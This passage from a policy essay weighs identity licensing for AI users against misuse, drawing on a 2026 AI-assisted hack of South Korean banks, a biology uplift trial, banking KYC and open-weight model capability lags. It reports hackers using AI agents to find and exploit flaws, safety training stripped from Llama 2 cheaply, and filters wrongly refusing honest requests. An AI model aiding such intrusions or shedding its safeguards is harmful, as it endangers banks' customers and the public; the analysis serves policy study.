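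A claim to be left alone is different because the interference itself is the wrong. A farmer who runs an open-weight model on his own computer is asking the state for nothing, so a duty to register restricts his use of something he already has. The state must justify that duty even if registration takes a minute and everyone passes. It may be able to, as Mill thought it could for poisons, but it often could not under a test as strict as Montana's.

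The comparison reverses when someone is refused service. If a company closes a man's account, only a right to AI helps him, because it would oblige the state to ensure he could get a suitable service somewhere. The same is true of a pensioner who is in effect refused because she has no valid ID to register with. A government that owed her access would have to find another way to enrol her.

People can hold both claims, as Reglitz does about the internet. A government could honour both by funding a chatbot for anyone who registers, while leaving people free to use other services or their own computers without registering.

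## How much user licensing would prevent misuse

A rule that burdens a right needs a benefit to justify it. South Korea's judges struck down the real-name law partly because it had hardly reduced abuse, and under Montana's test, officials would have to show that an identity check for AI users was necessary. Nobody has measured how much misuse such a check would prevent. The case for it is based on what identification can do in principle and on evidence from hacking, biology and banking.

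### What identification can do

Knowing who a user is can help prevent misuse in four ways. First, a provider can exclude known offenders by checking names against a list of sanctioned people or convicted hackers, though this does not prevent a first offence.

Identifying users can also deter misuse. Someone who has handed over a passport may hesitate to ask for help with a crime, and Mill proposed a register of poison buyers for the same reason. But users have to believe that the police will act on the record, so deterrence is weak against a hacker whose government will not extradite him.

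After a crime, licensing records can help the police trace the culprit if they know which account to look for, but stolen customer data, for example, does not show which chatbot the thief used.

A stable identity also lets a provider link repeat attempts by the same person. A banned user can get a new email address in minutes, but getting a second passport is much harder. The provider can also notice when several accounts, each asking for something innocuous, belong to one person pursuing a single plan. Linking accounts may be the most useful function of a stable identity for AI, and it does not require a name, since anonymous codes designed by cryptographers could also link them.

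### The case for access in proportion to capability

The best argument for licensing is that it would restore part of a barrier that AI has lowered. Breaking into a bank's database used to take years of learning, so many people who might have wanted to do it never could. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea said in October 2026 that people can now use AI to "hack with ease even without specialized skills", as Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. People who can hack only with AI's help are also the most likely to give up if they need a license, because they have invested little and have few other ways to do it. A passport check may deter a bored nineteen-year-old, though it won't stop a spy agency. Gun permits probably prevent some killings even though determined criminals get around them, so a modest obstacle can be worth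 having.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a general scheme in which access to a system becomes narrower and more conditional as its capability, autonomy and potential for harm rise. The first tier consists of deliberately limited systems for learning, which people could use anonymously and download freely. The second tier is for research and development, with registration, identity checks and monitoring that tighten as the systems improve. The third contains the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use, for vetted purposes and with full logging. Regulators would run the tiers, and an independent body would certify which tier a system belongs in.

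Toh and Jain would keep open-weight models out of the top tier because developers cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model therefore reveals little about the versions other people make from it.

Because the scheme leaves low-risk use alone, it answers the common complaint that licensing treats everybody as a suspect. Toh and Jain concede that misuse would continue. But they sort whole systems, placing each in the highest tier that any one of their criteria indicates. The ability to work for long periods with little supervision pushes a system towards the top tier, and many popular assistants now include coding agents that do this. A student might then have to belong to a vetted organisation to use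 such an assistant for a harmless essay. Sorting individual abilities instead would avoid the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this for hacking, and a single model can limit exploit-writing to a few users and still write essays for everybody.

### A screening example

The numbers below are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic. The first column describes a check on everyone who uses chatbots, and the second a check on people who apply for access to one dangerous ability, such as writing exploits. Each check catches 90 per cent of the malicious people it screens.

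| | All chatbot users | Applicants for a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1 billion | 100,000 |
| Malicious people among them | 1,000 (one in a million) | 100 (one in 1,000) |
| Malicious people stopped | 900 | 90 |
| Share of honest people wrongly refused | 0.1% | 1% |
| Honest people refused | about 1 million | 999 |
| Honest people refused for each malicious person stopped | about 1,111 | about 11 |

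The last row shows how many honest people the check refuses for each malicious person it stops. This is *f*(1 − *p*) / *cp*, where *p* is the share of people who are malicious, *c* the share of those whom the check catches, and *f* the share of honest people it wrongly refuses. When malicious people are very rare, the result is very large even if the check is good. The check on applicants wrongly refuses honest people ten times as often, but it refuses only about a hundredth as many for each malicious person it stops, because malicious people are a thousand times more common among the applicants.

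A security tester who is wrongly refused also loses less than someone shut out altogether, because the tester still has an ordinary chatbot. Mistakes are easier to correct in the smaller group too. If all 999 honest applicants appealed and each appeal took an hour, one full-time reviewer could handle them in about six months. A million appeals, even at ten minutes each, would occupy about 83 full-time reviewers for a year.

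Supporters of a general check can reply that it stops ten times as many malicious people, and that a million refusals might be justified if one of those 900 would otherwise have killed thousands. But a person who wants to do harm on that scale needs a dangerous ability, and the second check restricts access to that ability. Most of the others would use a chatbot for things like fraudulent letters, which they could write without it.

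A 90 per cent catch rate is also too generous for the general check, because a passport is poor evidence of its holder's plans. If the general check caught only 10 per cent of malicious applicants, it would refuse about 10,000 honest people for each malicious one. Vetting an applicant's employer and past work is more likely to reveal malicious intent. Both columns also assume that anyone the check stops cannot get a similar tool elsewhere.

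### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

In late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into several South Korean financial companies and stole customers' data. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, traced the servers involved and published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the hacker got into one bank through a service that let loan brokers check on applications, and into another through a system for employees' mobile work. Shinhan Bank reported that 25,000 people were affected, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000. By 22 October, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies, which exposed about 100,000 people's data. One person may not be behind all of these incidents.

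The main tool was ARTEX, an open-source agent that automates penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026), ARTEX has no language model of its own and connects to outside ones. The hacker mostly used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also ran GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. He asked Claude where to sell the stolen data.

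When a reporter asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team that investigated the attack, answered "All of it." He told Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, that the tools found flaws in websites and exploited them, work that used to need a specialist. This is good evidence for the first step in the argument for licensing, that AI can turn a novice into a competent hacker.

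The case gives much less reason to think that licensing would have stopped him. A list of known offenders would have helped only if he was on it, and his identity remains unconfirmed. He does not seem to have feared discovery. He left his chat histories in folders that anyone on the internet could open, and asked Claude to write him a CV as a security researcher, supplying his age (26) and university. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that he was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, and thought he was probably based in Guangdong. If so, he was working in China, which already requires chatbot companies to verify their users. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's view that he probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, in which case DeepSeek may never have known who he was.

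In *Papers at the Front Door* (2026), the newsletter writer Maureen Avis argues that no identity register "would have done the job any better", because investigators found the suspect through his own carelessness. That goes too far, because CrowdStrike produced only a probable profile, and a verified account might have supplied a name. An account record would also be more valuable against a more careful criminal, who would leave fewer clues. Avis is right that this hacker was not hiding behind an anonymous account, so the case gives little support to the idea that anonymity was the problem.

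Linking his attempts would have been the most promising approach, because anyone who could see all his activity would have noticed the same person attacking one bank after another. But he divided the work among several companies' models, so a provider that issued him a licence would have seen only the part done on its own models. A shared register of users could overcome this, but it would create the record of people's AI use that opponents of licensing fear most.

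A permit for hacking tools would also have had to cover ARTEX. Its pseudonymous developer published it on the code-hosting site GitHub and closed the source only on 8 October, after the attacks. That ended public updates but did not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

Meyers also blamed the banks for "poor hygiene" on the systems the hacker entered. He suggested that some may have tested their central banking systems but not the ones employees and brokers used. Better testing would have prevented much of the harm without asking anyone for identification. AI could help with that testing. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korean regulators are considering loosening the network separation rules that keep banks' internal systems separate from the internet, so that banks can use AI in their defences.

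### Biology and the limits of advice

Governments worry even more about biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much AI helps beginners in this field. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to learn a series of tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

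Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), and the group got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

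These figures put an upper limit on what a licence could have achieved in mid-2025. If AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.4, then denying it to every malicious novice would prevent about 29 per cent of their successes on such a task (0.4 divided by 1.4). At the top of the range, it would prevent about 62 per cent. A real licence would prevent fewer, since some malicious novices would still get access to AI. Malicious novices could also still use YouTube.

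However, the trial is already old for this field. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform experts with PhDs on tests of chemistry and biology. Models' strong test scores did not lead to laboratory success for the novices Hong and colleagues studied. That gap may persist because much of the difficulty lies in handling materials and equipment, but it would be unsafe to assume so. Even a small increase in the chance of a deliberate epidemic would justify some precaution, and very few people need detailed help with making viruses. Checking those few resembles the second column of the screening example.

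### Banking's long experiment with identity checks

Know-your-customer checks, an idea AI companies are borrowing, have had their longest trial in banking, where they have run for decades. Judged by the money that governments recover, the results are disappointing. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize and freeze about 0.2 per cent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. In 2020 the policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances, and that complying with them costs over a hundred times what governments recover.

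Both estimates rely heavily on guesses about criminal income, and recovered money is a poor measure of prevention. The checks may deter some people from laundering money, and bank records help convict people of other crimes. Still, it would be optimistic to expect more from checks on AI users. A criminal who wants to spend a large sum usually has to put it through a bank at some point, and banks nearly everywhere have similar duties, whereas a person who wants a capable model can download one.

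Banking also shows who gets refused under such a system. A bank that faces heavy penalties for serving the wrong customer, and earns little from a small account, has good reason to turn away anyone whose case looks complicated. Money-transfer firms, charities working in war zones and refugees without standard identity documents have all had trouble keeping accounts for this reason. An AI company under this pressure would probably do the same.

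### Models that anyone can download

A permit for a hosted model prevents misuse only if the people it excludes cannot do the same thing with an open-weight one. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Open-weight models* that, as of October 2026, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability, with GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model. Epoch AI puts the average lag across all abilities since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of eight to ten months on tests whose questions are not public, and four to six months on public ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train their models on the answers.

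Government testers have found similar results. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

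Models some months behind the most advanced ones can already do serious damage. Software makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

So a permit mostly delays misuse. The delay is valuable when defenders use it, as the partners in Project Glasswing did. It also lasts longer for beginners, who may not know how to run a large model themselves, though other companies can host a downloaded model and sell access to it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the AI Security Institute's warning that open-weight models are cheaper to run and that people can easily get past their safeguards.

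This suggests that a permit for a particular ability should have an expiry date. Once a downloadable model can do the same work, the permit burdens honest users while stopping hardly anyone, and the licensor should have to justify it again. OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes don't commit them to such a review.

A government could try to close the gap by banning capable open-weight models, as Toh and Jain propose for their top tier. The ban would apply to developers, and it would need China's agreement because Chinese companies make the leading models. It would also take useful tools from defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop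 millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' safety policies, calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, but a ban would not protect them from the models that criminals already have.

### Measures that burden users less

A provider can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that catch what the training misses. Users don't have to identify themselves for this to work, and someone who is wrongly refused loses one answer rather than an account. But these mistakes are far more common. If a billion people each sent ten requests a day and the filter wrongly refused 0.1 per cent, ten million honest requests would fail daily. Most of these users could rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but a security researcher or a virologist would be refused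 constantly, which is the best reason for offering a verified tier. Refusals also restrict what everyone may read. A law that dictated which topics a chatbot must refuse would regulate content directly, and American courts would probably judge it more strictly than a law requiring identity checks.

Monitoring accounts can catch misuse that refusals miss, because a pattern of requests may be suspicious even when no single request is. Anthropic discovered the 2025 hacking campaign this way. An identity check might well have accepted the hackers, who posed as a security firm. Monitoring responds to conduct, so honest users keep their access unless they do something that looks dangerous. But it also reduces their privacy. Avis cites a researcher's worry that companies cannot catch the cleverest attempts to copy their models without violating everyone's privacy, and the same is true of catching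 criminals. Automated scanning that shows staff only the flagged conversations and quickly deletes the rest would reduce the loss of privacy but not eliminate it.

Users and governments also have to trust the companies to do these things. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an action where a regulator would want a commitment. Some companies may do more than their policies promise, but the low scores are a fair objection to relying on voluntary safeguards instead of a licence. The natural answer is a law requiring the safeguards, which would put the duty on a few companies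 rather than on their customers.

For biology, checks on materials are an attractive alternative. Anyone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence normally has to obtain DNA, and many companies that make DNA to order already compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. The check comes at the physical stage, where the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues struggled, and it applies whether the advice came from Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook. An amateur biologist or a small laboratory in a poor country may find it hard to prove a legitimate purpose, but the check affects far fewer people than a check on chatbot users and doesn't interfere with what anybody reads or writes. The main weakness is that a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't check, so governments would need to make screening compulsory. Hacking has no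 equivalent check, because a hacker needs only a computer and an internet connection.

Punishment after the fact leaves innocent users alone, at least in principle, and Mill would have preferred it in most cases. It works tolerably for fraud within one country but badly when the suspect lives in a country that will not cooperate, as may happen with the South Korean attacks. It also comes too late to stop an epidemic. Punishment can burden rights too. If a law made it a crime to ask a chatbot for "dangerous" information but did not define "dangerous", a novelist researching a poisoning would have good reason not to ask.
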